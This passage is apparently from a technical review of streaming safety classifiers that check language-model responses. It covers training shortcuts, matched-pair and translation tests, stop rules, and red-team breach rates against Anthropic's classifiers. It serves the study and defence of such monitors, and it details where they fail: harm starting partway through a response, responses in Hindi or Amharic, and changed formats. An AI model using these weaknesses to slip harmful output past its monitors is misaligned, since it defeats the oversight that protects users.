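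Hiding the response measures how much a classifier can infer from the prompt, but not how it weighs the prompt against a response it can see, which matched pairs measure. A classifier could score well with the response hidden and still judge every matched pair correctly.

### How the training data rewarded the shortcut

The first-phase training data for HaloGuard 2.0 contained 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were harmful. In 97.8 per cent of the harmful responses, the harm began at the first token. The developers generated these harmful responses using language models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately.

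Each token in the training data has its own label. For a response with its onset at token o, the label is

yₜ = 0 for t < o, and yₜ = 1 for t ≥ o

When the onset is the first token, the correct label is "harmful" before the response contains any substantive content. The classifier can label that token correctly only by predicting from the prompt. It then rarely needs to revise that prediction, because the label almost never changes within a response.

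However, the prompt alone would not have been enough. Of the training responses, 264,059 answered prompts from the harmful part of the constitution. A rule that flagged all of these would be right at most 75 per cent of the time, or up to 95 per cent if it also let every refusal through. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that all the harmful responses and all the refusals answered prompts from that part. They still support the explanation HarmBench suggested. Using only the prompt and whether the response was a refusal, a classifier could fit most of the training data without learning to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that also engages with the question.

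### Training on twins

Lenin and colleagues first tried to reduce false positives by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as harmless. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, and they concluded that the classifier had begun to treat entire topics as safe. Karne found a similar effect with prompts. After Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that looked dangerous to the training data, without any rewordings, the share of harmful requests Qwen3Guard caught, among those the language model would have answered, fell from 42 to 4 per cent.

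The harmless mirrors in the HaloGuard constitution already paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. For the second phase of training, the developers did the same with responses. They generated 106,043 responses, about half of them harmful, and paired every harmless response with a harmful one that answered the same prompt in similar vocabulary and at similar length. The same language model wrote both responses in each pair, and another model checked their labels. Of the harmful responses, 51.2 per cent start with something harmless, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The developers generated this opening separately from the harmful continuation, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began.

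Training minimises a weighted average of the errors at each token:

L = Σ wₜ · CE(yₜ, pₜ) / Σ wₜ

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct label. In responses that change from harmless to harmful, the weight wₜ is 3 for tokens within 16 positions of the onset and 1 for all others. The first phase used a weight of 5, but that weight had little effect on the total because so few responses contained a change.

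A different way of labelling tokens might also discourage the shortcut. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an activation probe for models that process images and text. They labelled the prompt and the early part of a response as ordinary, even if the response later turned harmful, and gave the warning label only to the position just before the harm began. This training penalises the probe for treating a harmful-looking prompt as a warning sign. But someone has to choose the position by hand, and harm often emerges gradually. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a position too early causes unnecessary interventions, while choosing one too late lets harmful text through.

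Training on the twins did not produce a better classifier by itself. In an earlier round of development, the corrected HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 69.1 on six test sets, compared with 72.8 for the first-phase classifier. Retraining from scratch on both sets of data gave 70.7. According to Lenin and colleagues, the corrected model no longer relied on the prompt, but its scores were so close together that no single threshold separated harmful from harmless responses well. They solved this by averaging the two models, weight by weight:

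θ_released = ½ θ_first phase + ½ θ_corrected

The result kept much of the correction and recovered the wider range of scores, but it was worse than the corrected model at detecting harm that begins partway through a response.

### Gains on the six test sets

The released classifier averages an F1 of 83.6, up from 72.8. Across all six sets, it raises 912 false positives, 38 per cent fewer than the first-phase classifier's 1,465.

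| Test set | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% → 0.0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% |
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |

If the classifier now relies less on the prompt, false positives should fall most where many harmful-sounding prompts get harmless responses. Lenin and colleagues identify XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest as the two sets where such responses dominate, and the false positive rate fell by more than 60 per cent on both. On Aegis 2.0, the false positive rate hardly changed, but the miss rate dropped by two thirds. The second phase must therefore have changed something besides the classifier's reliance on the prompt.

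Some of the improvement may not carry over to other data. The developers planned the second phase by taking the errors they judged genuine from an internal set and these same six test sets, sorting them by type, and generating new responses for each type. They screened out exact copies and near-duplicates of the 12,347 test responses, but the new data could still be tailored to the tests. For example, one type of error was flagging an innocent use of a word such as "coke", and that word is also one of the XSTest examples.

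Lenin and colleagues checked whether they had fitted the thresholds too closely to the test sets. They chose thresholds on one half of each set and got an F1 of 83.3 on the other. This check does not address the training data, which errors from both halves had already influenced. The multilingual version has the same weakness.

This also affects comparisons with other classifiers. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard that read the full response both average 83.57, which is 0.06 below HaloGuard 2.0's score of 83.63 but above its other score of 83.3. HaloGuard 2.0 is far smaller and classifies the response as it is being generated, so matching them would still be impressive. Confirming that it matches them would take a test set that was not used in its development.

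### When different models write the twins

In an earlier version of the corrective data, the two texts in each pair came from different language models, a flaw that also casts doubt on the matched-pair test. After training on this data, the classifier got 88 per cent of the 332 test pairs right, up from 13.9 per cent, but its average F1 on the six test sets rose by only 0.16.

If one language model writes the harmless twins and another writes the harmful ones, the classifier can learn to distinguish the models' styles instead of the content. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two results to this, so they later had the same model write both twins.

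A classifier that recognises the writer would score higher on the test pairs only if those pairs had a similar difference in style. Lenin and colleagues say that the pipeline behind the second-phase data also produced the test pairs, and warn that this favours classifiers trained on that data. They do not say which models wrote the test twins. If the two responses in a pair came from different models, a classifier could pass the test without judging content. The gap may also have a cause unrelated to style. The six test sets may contain few responses that turn harmful partway through, so a classifier that learned to detect them might gain little there.

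Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair result for the released classifier, so there is no direct measurement of how far it still relies on the prompt. The first-phase classifier's low score is more trustworthy, because that classifier had not trained on the corrective data and so could not have learned its style. However, only 2.2 per cent of the harmful responses in its training data began harmlessly, so it may have failed on some pairs because it had rarely seen harm that starts late. Adding pairs in which the harm begins immediately would help to distinguish this lack of exposure from reliance on the prompt.

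Another benchmark shows that word overlap can help distinguish harmful from non-harmful responses to the same prompt. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected four harmful and eight non-harmful responses to each harmful prompt and tested whether methods for measuring harm ranked the harmful ones higher. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures based on the words a text shares with a reference, did better than language models acting as judges.

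The reference in this benchmark is a harmful response to the prompt, so other harmful responses are likely to share words with it. A deployed classifier has no such reference, but it may have been trained on similar harmful texts. The judges also overrated responses that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. Even so, the result shows why twins need to match in vocabulary.

A tester can check a set of pairs for such clues before using it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measure how strongly a word leans towards one label. In simplified form, with c for the number of times it appears in safe or unsafe contexts, the measure is

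polarisation = |c_safe − c_unsafe| / (c_safe + c_unsafe)

A word that appears 90 times in harmful responses and 10 times in harmless ones has a polarisation of 0.8. In well-matched pairs, common words should have a polarisation close to zero. Training a simple word-counting classifier on half of the pairs and testing it on the rest would also help. If it can tell the harmful responses from the harmless ones, their vocabulary contains clues that a larger classifier could use too.

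Word counts may miss differences in style, so the tester should also swap the writers. If model A wrote the harmless twins and model B the harmful ones, a second set should reverse their roles. A classifier that recognises writers would do well on one set and rank many of the pairs in the wrong order on the other.

The responses that Mishra and colleagues collected could provide pairs with less of this problem. Of their prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven, so about 490 prompts have both harmful and harmless responses. Every model produced both kinds, so which model wrote a response is a weaker clue to its label, although the Gemma models gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the Llama and Qwen models. A tester would still have to select responses that match in vocabulary and length.

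## Changes of language and output format

A format test changes the language or format of a response but keeps its content the same, unlike a matched pair, which changes the content and leaves the wording and format almost the same. For example, the same instructions for fixing a bicycle brake can be written in English or Hindi, as prose, as a table or as a data file. A classifier that judges content should classify every version the same way.

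### Building the test

The tester takes responses that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, converts each one into every language and format of interest, and measures the classifier's miss rate and false positive rate in each. Both rates are necessary because a classifier that blocked everything written in Amharic would have a miss rate of zero in Amharic. Since the content is the same in every language and format, a difference in rates between two of them can't be due to one having harder cases.

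The test also needs a placebo, a change that should have no effect, such as an extra space at the end. If the placebo changes 3 per cent of verdicts and translation changes 5 per cent, only about 2 percentage points are due to the language. Some formats should also be kept out of the training data. A classifier trained on prose, German and tables may have learned each one separately, so its results on a format that was not in its training data are better evidence of whether it judges content.

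Changing a prompt's language without also changing its content is hard. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models themselves gave unsafe answers in ten languages. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much harder a prompt became to answer safely in another language, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. Testers should therefore check the outliers for mistranslation, even if the translations are good on average.

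Translating finished responses is also a safer way to test a classifier than asking a model the same question in each language, because the model's responses can differ in content as well as language. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English. In a sample the researchers read from these 22, the English responses complied in detail, while those in languages with less training data were brief refusals.

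Turning prose into code can also change the content, since a working program may be more useful to an attacker than a description of one. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents classifiers for AI agents, has its annotators judge code by what it does and ignore disclaimers. If the prose and the code get different labels under that rule, the content has changed and the pair doesn't belong in an invariance test.

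### Translating a request around a fixed action

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, the placebo-controlled study of rewording and translation, comes from the company Kontext. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as by sending an email or booking a hotel. Before each tool call, a classifier reads the user's request, the agent's work so far and the proposed action, then decides whether to block the action.

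The researchers used 1,220 such steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from 589 agent runs and only 58 different requests. They translated the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and changed nothing else in the input. They also reworded each request in English in six ways: with typing errors, with different vocabulary, tersely, politely and at length, casually, and in a person's own words. As a placebo, they added a space at the end and collapsed double spaces. Two language models from different developers checked each rewrite, and a person read all of them except the Swahili and Amharic ones, which nobody on the team could read. After these checks, the researchers corrected four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

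Of the 19 classifiers, 14 were general-purpose language models with instructions to judge the action, four were purpose-built for agents, and one was a control. These are some of the results, with translation averaged over the languages that each classifier received:

| Classifier | Verdicts changed by placebo | Excess over placebo, English rewording | Excess over placebo, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
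| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | 0.6 | not run |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4B | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B (purpose-built) | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG, 4B (purpose-built) | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent, 7B (purpose-built) | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

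Between 12.4 and 14.9 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts changed under each rewording, but nearly as many changed under the placebo, in which the researchers altered only the spaces. Without the placebo, gpt-oss-120b would look like the classifier most sensitive to wording.

The largest excess for a general-purpose classifier under English rewording, 1.4 points, is an average over the six rewordings, and individual rewordings reached 2.3 points. Even when the excess is small, one kind of error can shift more. For example, the polite, wordy version of the requests lowered Nemotron 3 Nano's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0 points.

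Every classifier that moved at all moved more under translation, though the difference was tiny for Gemma 4 12B. Across nine classifiers with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average difference ranged from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. Amharic was the only language with a non-Latin script, so the study can't show whether the script or the scarcity of Amharic training data caused the larger difference.

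The change of language affected each model's errors differently. Nemotron 3.5 blocked 33.8 per cent of safe steps when the request was in English and 5.0 percentage points more when it was in Amharic. The 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano missed 46.0 per cent of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 points more in Amharic. ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts, but many of the changes were improvements, since its false positive rate of 43.8 per cent fell by 3.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the language.

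A few requests account for much of the effect. When a request for the best-rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, the share of its 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12 to 92 per cent, a change of about 21 verdicts. TS-Guard's total excess over placebo in Turkish, across 58 requests, was about 59 verdicts. The researchers treated the 589 runs as independent when calculating confidence intervals, but verdicts tend to shift in similar ways across runs that share a request. They acknowledge that the intervals are probably too narrow, so some of the smaller shifts they report as significant may be due to chance.

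The design also mixes the effect of a foreign language with the effect of mixing languages. In about 60 per cent of steps, the agent's earlier notes had already restated the request in English, so translating the request left the two in different languages. TS-Guard exceeded its placebo by 4.1 points on those steps and by 2.4 on the others, which suggests that it reacted partly to the mismatch. Nemotron 3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 1.8 points on the mismatched steps and 2.8 on the others, and may be reacting to the foreign language itself. Translating the entire record would separate the two effects.

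Gemini 3.8 Flash appears perfectly robust to changes in the request's language, but a control suggests this is because it makes no use of the request. The same model, run without the request, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons.

The study shows how a foreign-language prompt can affect the verdict on a fixed action, which matters for an exchange classifier because it reads the prompt as well as the response. But it leaves open whether any of these classifiers would recognise a harmful response written in Amharic.

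### Why the 2025 figures were so much higher

Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found flip rates of 36 to 75 per cent, but only within a small band of responses and without subtracting a placebo. They also tested none of the agent study's classifiers, and they changed the text being judged, whereas the agent study changed only the request before it.

The label flip rate also rises with the number of rewordings. In the agent study, each of the six rewordings changed between 4.3 and 6.1 per cent of Nemotron 3 Nano's verdicts. The share of steps with at least one flip could be anywhere from 6.1 per cent, if the same steps changed every time, to 30.7 per cent, the sum of the six rates, if different steps changed each time. The same verdicts can therefore produce an excess of 1.4 points or a flip rate of up to about 31 per cent.

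### Error rates by language

Lenin and colleagues provide the best breakdown for responses written in another language. They trained a second version of HaloGuard 2.0 for 17 languages and tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which has the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so the subject matter doesn't vary.

| Language of the response | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
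| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

Of about 284 harmful responses in each language, the classifier missed 13 in English and 63 in Hindi. About 20 per cent of the responses it flagged in English were harmless, compared with about 45 per cent in Hindi.

A separate threshold for Hindi wouldn't solve the problem, because both error rates are higher in Hindi. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful responses but flag even more harmless ones. A separate threshold would help if a classifier were only stricter in one language than in another, as Nemotron 3.5 was with the Amharic requests. According to *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a classifier that passes harmful text in an altered form either didn't read the content or read it and classified it as safe,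 and more training on verdicts can fix only the second fault. The error rates don't show which happened in Hindi.

Poor Hindi translations in the test set could also be to blame, but another classifier's results make them less likely to be the whole explanation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average for eight of the 17 languages, including Hindi and Thai. On these, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that reads full responses has an F1 of 77.5, against 79.3 in English. The multilingual HaloGuard averages 81.1 on the same eight, against 87.1 in English, a drop about three times as large. An average over eight languages could still hide one very bad result. Other classifiers also do poorly in particular languages. WildGuard's F1 is 74.5 in English and 71.8 in French, but only 44.4 in Arabic.

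The HaloGuard figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Lenin and colleagues generated corrective training data from the classifier's failures on this same test set, as they had done for the English version. Total misses across the 17 languages then fell from 1,531 to 360, and false positives fell from 1,999 to 1,482. Testing on new conversations would show how much of that improvement carries over.

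Outside English, the training data also doesn't mark where the harm begins, so every harmful response is treated as harmful from its first token. In English, this kind of data led the first-phase classifier to judge the prompt more than the response. The multilingual version may have the same fault, and its error rates on PolyGuardPrompts might not show it. Translating the matched pairs into Hindi would test this directly. The researchers also note that every training example is in a single language, so responses that mix languages are only partly covered.

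### Code, tables and reasoning traces

The evidence on other formats is much thinner. A brief search turned up no controlled study that tests a classifier on the same harmful and harmless responses written as prose, code, tables and structured data. In their weekly red teaming, Lenin and colleagues track attempts to evade the classifier by changing the format of harmful content, but they publish no success rates. Those rates would show only how often the classifier misses harmful content. An operator also needs to know how often it blocks a harmless table or program, which red teaming doesn't measure.

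There is more evidence on reasoning traces, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. Traces are long, informal and loosely organised, and in them a model may weigh up a harmful request at length before declining it. They therefore differ from the final answers that a classifier may have been trained on. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers and did not test it on traces.

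The Qwen team did include traces in their training data. For a test set, they gave prompts from BeaverTails to several reasoning models and had people label the resulting traces and answers. The table sets the F1 scores on this material beside those on the ordinary BeaverTails responses:

| Classifier | BeaverTails responses | Reasoning traces and answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 84.4 | 71.4 |
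| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 68.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, full response | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, token by token | 86.0 | 85.4 |

WildGuard lost 13 points, Llama Guard 3 gained four, and the versions of Qwen3Guard lost little. The traces in Qwen3Guard's training data may well have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate format from content. The two columns use different texts by different models, with labels from different annotators, and the share of harmful texts may also differ, which would affect F1.

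Part of the difficulty with traces may come from the policy. The Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for texts that some policies would forbid and others would allow. Counting those texts as harmful raised the 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 on the traces from 77.1 to 82.5, but on ordinary BeaverTails responses only from 86.0 to 86.6. This may be because traces contain more borderline material, such as reasoning about a method that the model never explains to the user.

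The team also measured how quickly the token-by-token classifier flags harm. In almost 86 per cent of 813 final answers, the first flag fell in the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the harm. In about 66.8 per cent of 569 samples that included traces, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. These are different measures, and 128 tokens is much longer than a sentence, so the gap between the percentages doesn't show how much harder traces are to classify.

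Two benchmarks deal specifically with traces. *HarmThoughts* (2026) covers harmful behaviour within them. *TRACE* (2026) also tests whether three classifiers that explain their verdicts identify the passage that supports each verdict, which could catch a classifier that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. To isolate the effect of format, a tester would have to put the same passage in a trace and in a final answer, under a policy that treats the two alike.

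### Responses that depend on the prompt

Translation and reformatting leave the content in the response, so an output classifier can in principle detect it. Other responses have no definite content without the prompt. For example, "Yes, the second one, twice a day" could be sound advice about cough medicine or help with poisoning someone.

An output classifier computes its verdict from the response r alone. If r is harmless after prompt p and harmful after prompt p′, the classifier gives both exchanges the same verdict f(r) and must be wrong about one of them, however it is trained. An exchange classifier computes f(p, r), so it can give the two exchanges different verdicts. A suitable test would keep the response and change the prompt, which reverses the matched pair.

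The evidence that exchange classifiers do better is the red-teaming comparison by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, shown here with each arrangement's refusal rate on live traffic:

| | Older arrangement | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious breaches | 13 | 2 |
| Breaches per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Share of live traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

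The fall in the breach rate could easily be due to chance. If both arrangements had the same true rate, about 3.7 of the 15 breaches would be expected under the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would occur under it about one time in four.

The refusal rates strengthen the case a little. The exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the older arrangement, so its fewer breaches are unlikely to come from being stricter. In four breaches of the older arrangement, attackers got answers to all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. These breaches took 27 hours of work on average. The exchange classifier had one such breach, which took 100 hours.

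Two later Anthropic systems also judge the response in the context of its prompt. One had five serious breaches in 569,000 queries, and the other had one in 198,000. Adding the first exchange classifier brings the total to eight in 993,000. If the true rate had been the same as in the older arrangement, a total this low would occur about one time in 22. That calculation treats queries as independent, although one participant may send thousands. The later systems also differed from the older arrangement in using newer models and, in one case, an activation probe.

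Even a reliable difference would not prove that reading the prompt caused it, because the two setups also differed in the model they protected and the size of their classifiers. The older setup protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is harder to dismiss. Running the larger classifier on the same responses with and without their prompts would separate the effect of size from that of context.

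## Deciding before the response is finished

A streaming classifier that reads the prompt still has only part of the response. The sentence that would show whether the response is harmful may not have been generated yet, so an early decision has to rely on the prompt, the topic, the tone and the first few words. A classifier should not depend on most of these features.

### What changes when the text is incomplete

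Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. It flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless responses when it judged them whole, but 36.8 per cent when it judged each growing prefix. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, report a similar problem with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that reads full responses. On their test set, StreamSafe, it had an F1 of 95.3 on complete responses, but it flagged 45.4 per cent of the harmless ones at some point as the response grew.

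Part of the increase comes from checking more often, just as testing more rewordings raises the label flip rate. With 16 independent checks and a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, a classifier would stop 48 per cent of harmless responses. Successive prefixes overlap, so the checks are not independent and the real effect is probably smaller.

To judge the timing of a verdict, a tester needs to know where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues define the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe under its policy. If a response restates the question, adds a caveat and then gives a forbidden procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure. Streaming can then go wrong in ways that ordinary scoring doesn't distinguish:

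| Response | First flag | What happens | Ordinary scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | At any point | The service cuts off a response that would have stayed harmless | False positive |
| Harmful | Before the onset | The service stops it before any harm appears | Correct |
| Harmful | After the onset | The user may already have seen harmful text | Correct |
| Harmful | Never | The user gets the full response | Miss |

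A flag before the onset may be a good forecast or a guess from the prompt. The first-phase HaloGuard 2.0 typically fired 40 tokens early on the matched pairs, and these early flags counted as correct on the harmful responses but as false alarms on their harmless twins. A late flag leaks every token between the onset and the stop. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text if a provider can't accept any leakage on its most severe policies.

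### One label for every token

The simplest training signal gives every token the label of the finished response, as Anthropic did in its 2025 classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues explain what goes wrong when two responses begin with the same harmless prefix and only one turns harmful. The classifier sees the same text twice, once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". If a share q of the responses that begin this way turn harmful, and the classifier gives the prefix a probability p, its average loss there is

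−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so with one response of each kind, the best score for a harmless prefix is 0.5. The classifier can do better only by finding something else that predicts how the response will end, such as an alarming word in the prompt or a tone that often precedes harmful answers. Full-response labels therefore encourage the classifier to use surface features at the positions where the content doesn't yet show whether the response will be harmful.

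Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of their activation probe in two ways. Let zₜ be the probe's raw score at token t, in log-odds, so that the probability of harm is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). They first average the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

With a window of three tokens, raw scores of −3, 5 and −3 average −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 42 per cent. The middle token alone would have given 99 per cent. Smoothing therefore keeps a single high-scoring token from getting a response flagged. The researchers used a window of 16 tokens in training, but in use they replaced it with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

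The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

L = Σ wₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / T) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / T)

Here y is the label of the full exchange, CE is the cross-entropy, and T, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose the smoothed scores at three successive positions are −3, −1 and 4:

| Position | Smoothed score | Probability of harm | Weight | Loss if the response is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
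|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.992 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Plain average | | | | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.03 | 3.99 |

The probe did well on the harmful response, giving its harmless opening low scores and flagging it later, but the same scores on the harmless response are a false alarm. A plain average penalises both equally. The weighted loss barely penalises the low scores on the harmful response's opening but heavily penalises the false alarm, which suits a system where one flag ends the response.

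However, this loss does not penalize the probe for firing early. If the probe had scored 4 at all three positions of the harmful response, the loss would have been 0.02, slightly lower than with the correct timing. Firing on the prompt substantially increases the loss only if the training data also contains harmless responses to the same kind of prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming. Attacks succeeded most often against the version trained with neither change. Either change alone lowered the success rate, and with both it was about 1.4 per cent. The comparison counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, so it doesn't measure how early the probe flags attacks. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the researchers' separate classifiers did, which may mean it relies more on topic.

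### Labels that change at the onset

A developer can avoid the conflict over shared prefixes by labelling tokens "harmless" before the onset and "harmful" after it, but must first find the onset. According to Lenin and colleagues, the Qwen team had a language model continue each unsafe response from every prefix and scored the results with the full-response version of Qwen3Guard. The team chose the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe and had a language model confirm the choice.

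Lenin and colleagues used a more direct method for their first training set. They had a language model quote the first passage that made each response unsafe, then used software to find the quotation in the text. They excluded responses on which two language-model judges disagreed. They didn't need to search the second set this way because they had generated its harmless openings separately.

These methods measure slightly different things. The Qwen team's search for likely continuations can place the boundary before anything harmful appears, if the prompt and the first words already make a harmful ending probable. The confirmation step should catch some of these cases. A label based on a quoted passage is tied more closely to content, because the passage has to exist in the text.

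After trying two ways of locating harmful words and finding neither reliable, Li and colleagues used a simpler method to label the training data for their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model judged each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence received the label "harmful". The labels therefore depend partly on part of speech, which is a surface feature. In a harmful sentence that mentions water and a spoon, both words count as harmful, while the prepositions count as harmless. The classifier sees the preceding text, so it can still learn that "water" is harmful only in some contexts. Li and colleagues found that it mostly stopped responses at verbs and nouns, which they took as a sign that it attended to harmful actions and their objects, but the labels alone would produce the same pattern.

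### When to stop

Even a well-trained classifier needs a rule that turns its scores into a decision. A single threshold reacts quickly but stops on isolated spikes. Requiring several high scores in a row avoids that, at the risk of missing a very short harmful answer. HaloGuard 2.0 combines the two and stops at the first token t where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

Lenin and colleagues took the two-token condition from Qwen3Guard, though with a threshold of their own, and added the single-token one. Some invented scores show the difference:

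| Scores | One score of at least 0.90 | Two in a row of at least 0.70 | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.94, 0.12 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| 0.98 (a one-token response) | Stops | Continues | Stops |

Every candidate rule for the English classifier had to be able to stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. A rule that needs a long run of high scores misses these responses but can still do well on average on test sets, where they are rare. The multilingual classifier does not fully meet this standard. It needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot flag a response of one or two tokens.

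The Streaming Content Monitor instead stops a response once it has judged k tokens harmful, wherever they occur. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, from about 84 to 98 per cent, but lowered recall, the share of harmful responses that were flagged, from about 99 to 91 per cent. Because the count never resets, a long, harmless explanation could be stopped when a short one with the same content would not be. For example, a classifier that wrongly marks one harmless token in 200 would, on average, reach a limit of five after 1,000 tokens of harmless text.

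### Forecasting the rest of the response

If the missing text is the problem, a classifier could try to predict it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe StreamGuard, which scores a prefix by how harmful its likely continuations are. To make the training targets, they had four language models write four continuations each for a prefix, and an existing classifier scored the 16 results s₁ … s₁₆. The target is the mean:

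v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

A prefix with 12 clearly harmful continuations and 4 harmless ones gets a target of 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when the response in the training data turned harmful. A full-response label would reflect only that one response.

On six sets of labelled responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the token-by-token Qwen3Guard of the same size. Kavumba and colleagues also measured timing on the Qwen team's 813 harmful responses, counting a flag as on time if it came before the end of the sentence annotators had marked. StreamGuard flagged 92.6 per cent on time and Qwen3Guard 89.9 per cent, a difference of about 22 responses.

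How the 16 scores become one target has a large effect:

| Target | On time | False positive rate, XSTest-Response | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the scores | 95.1% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Mean | 92.6% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Lowest of the scores | 82.5% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Training on the worst continuation makes the classifier quicker but less accurate. The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8 per cent of the 813 harmful responses on time with continuations from one Llama model alone, and 85.9 per cent with continuations from one Qwen model alone. If a provider's model refuses more often than these models, the forecasts would overstate the risk of harm.

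Forecasting can also be used to check a classifier's verdict. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that runs only when the token-by-token Qwen3Guard flags a response. A second copy of the classifier, with some extra weights, predicts how the response will continue, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o as the protected model, the average share of harmless requests refused fell from 28.4 to 7.2 per cent. Removing the forecast brought it back to 28.7 per cent, so the forecast accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The attack success rate rose only slightly, from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent.

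With this remedy, the response continues while the second copy writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so a user may see harmful text in the meantime unless the service holds it back.

### Checking a sentence at a time

SentGuard, a classifier by Yu and colleagues, waits for a complete sentence before judging. It checks the text up to the end of that sentence while the language model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In their tests, chunks averaged about ten tokens and checks averaged 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes about 62 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so each check finishes before the chunk does. The checks therefore add only 36 milliseconds to the complete response, compared with 576 milliseconds if generation paused for every check.

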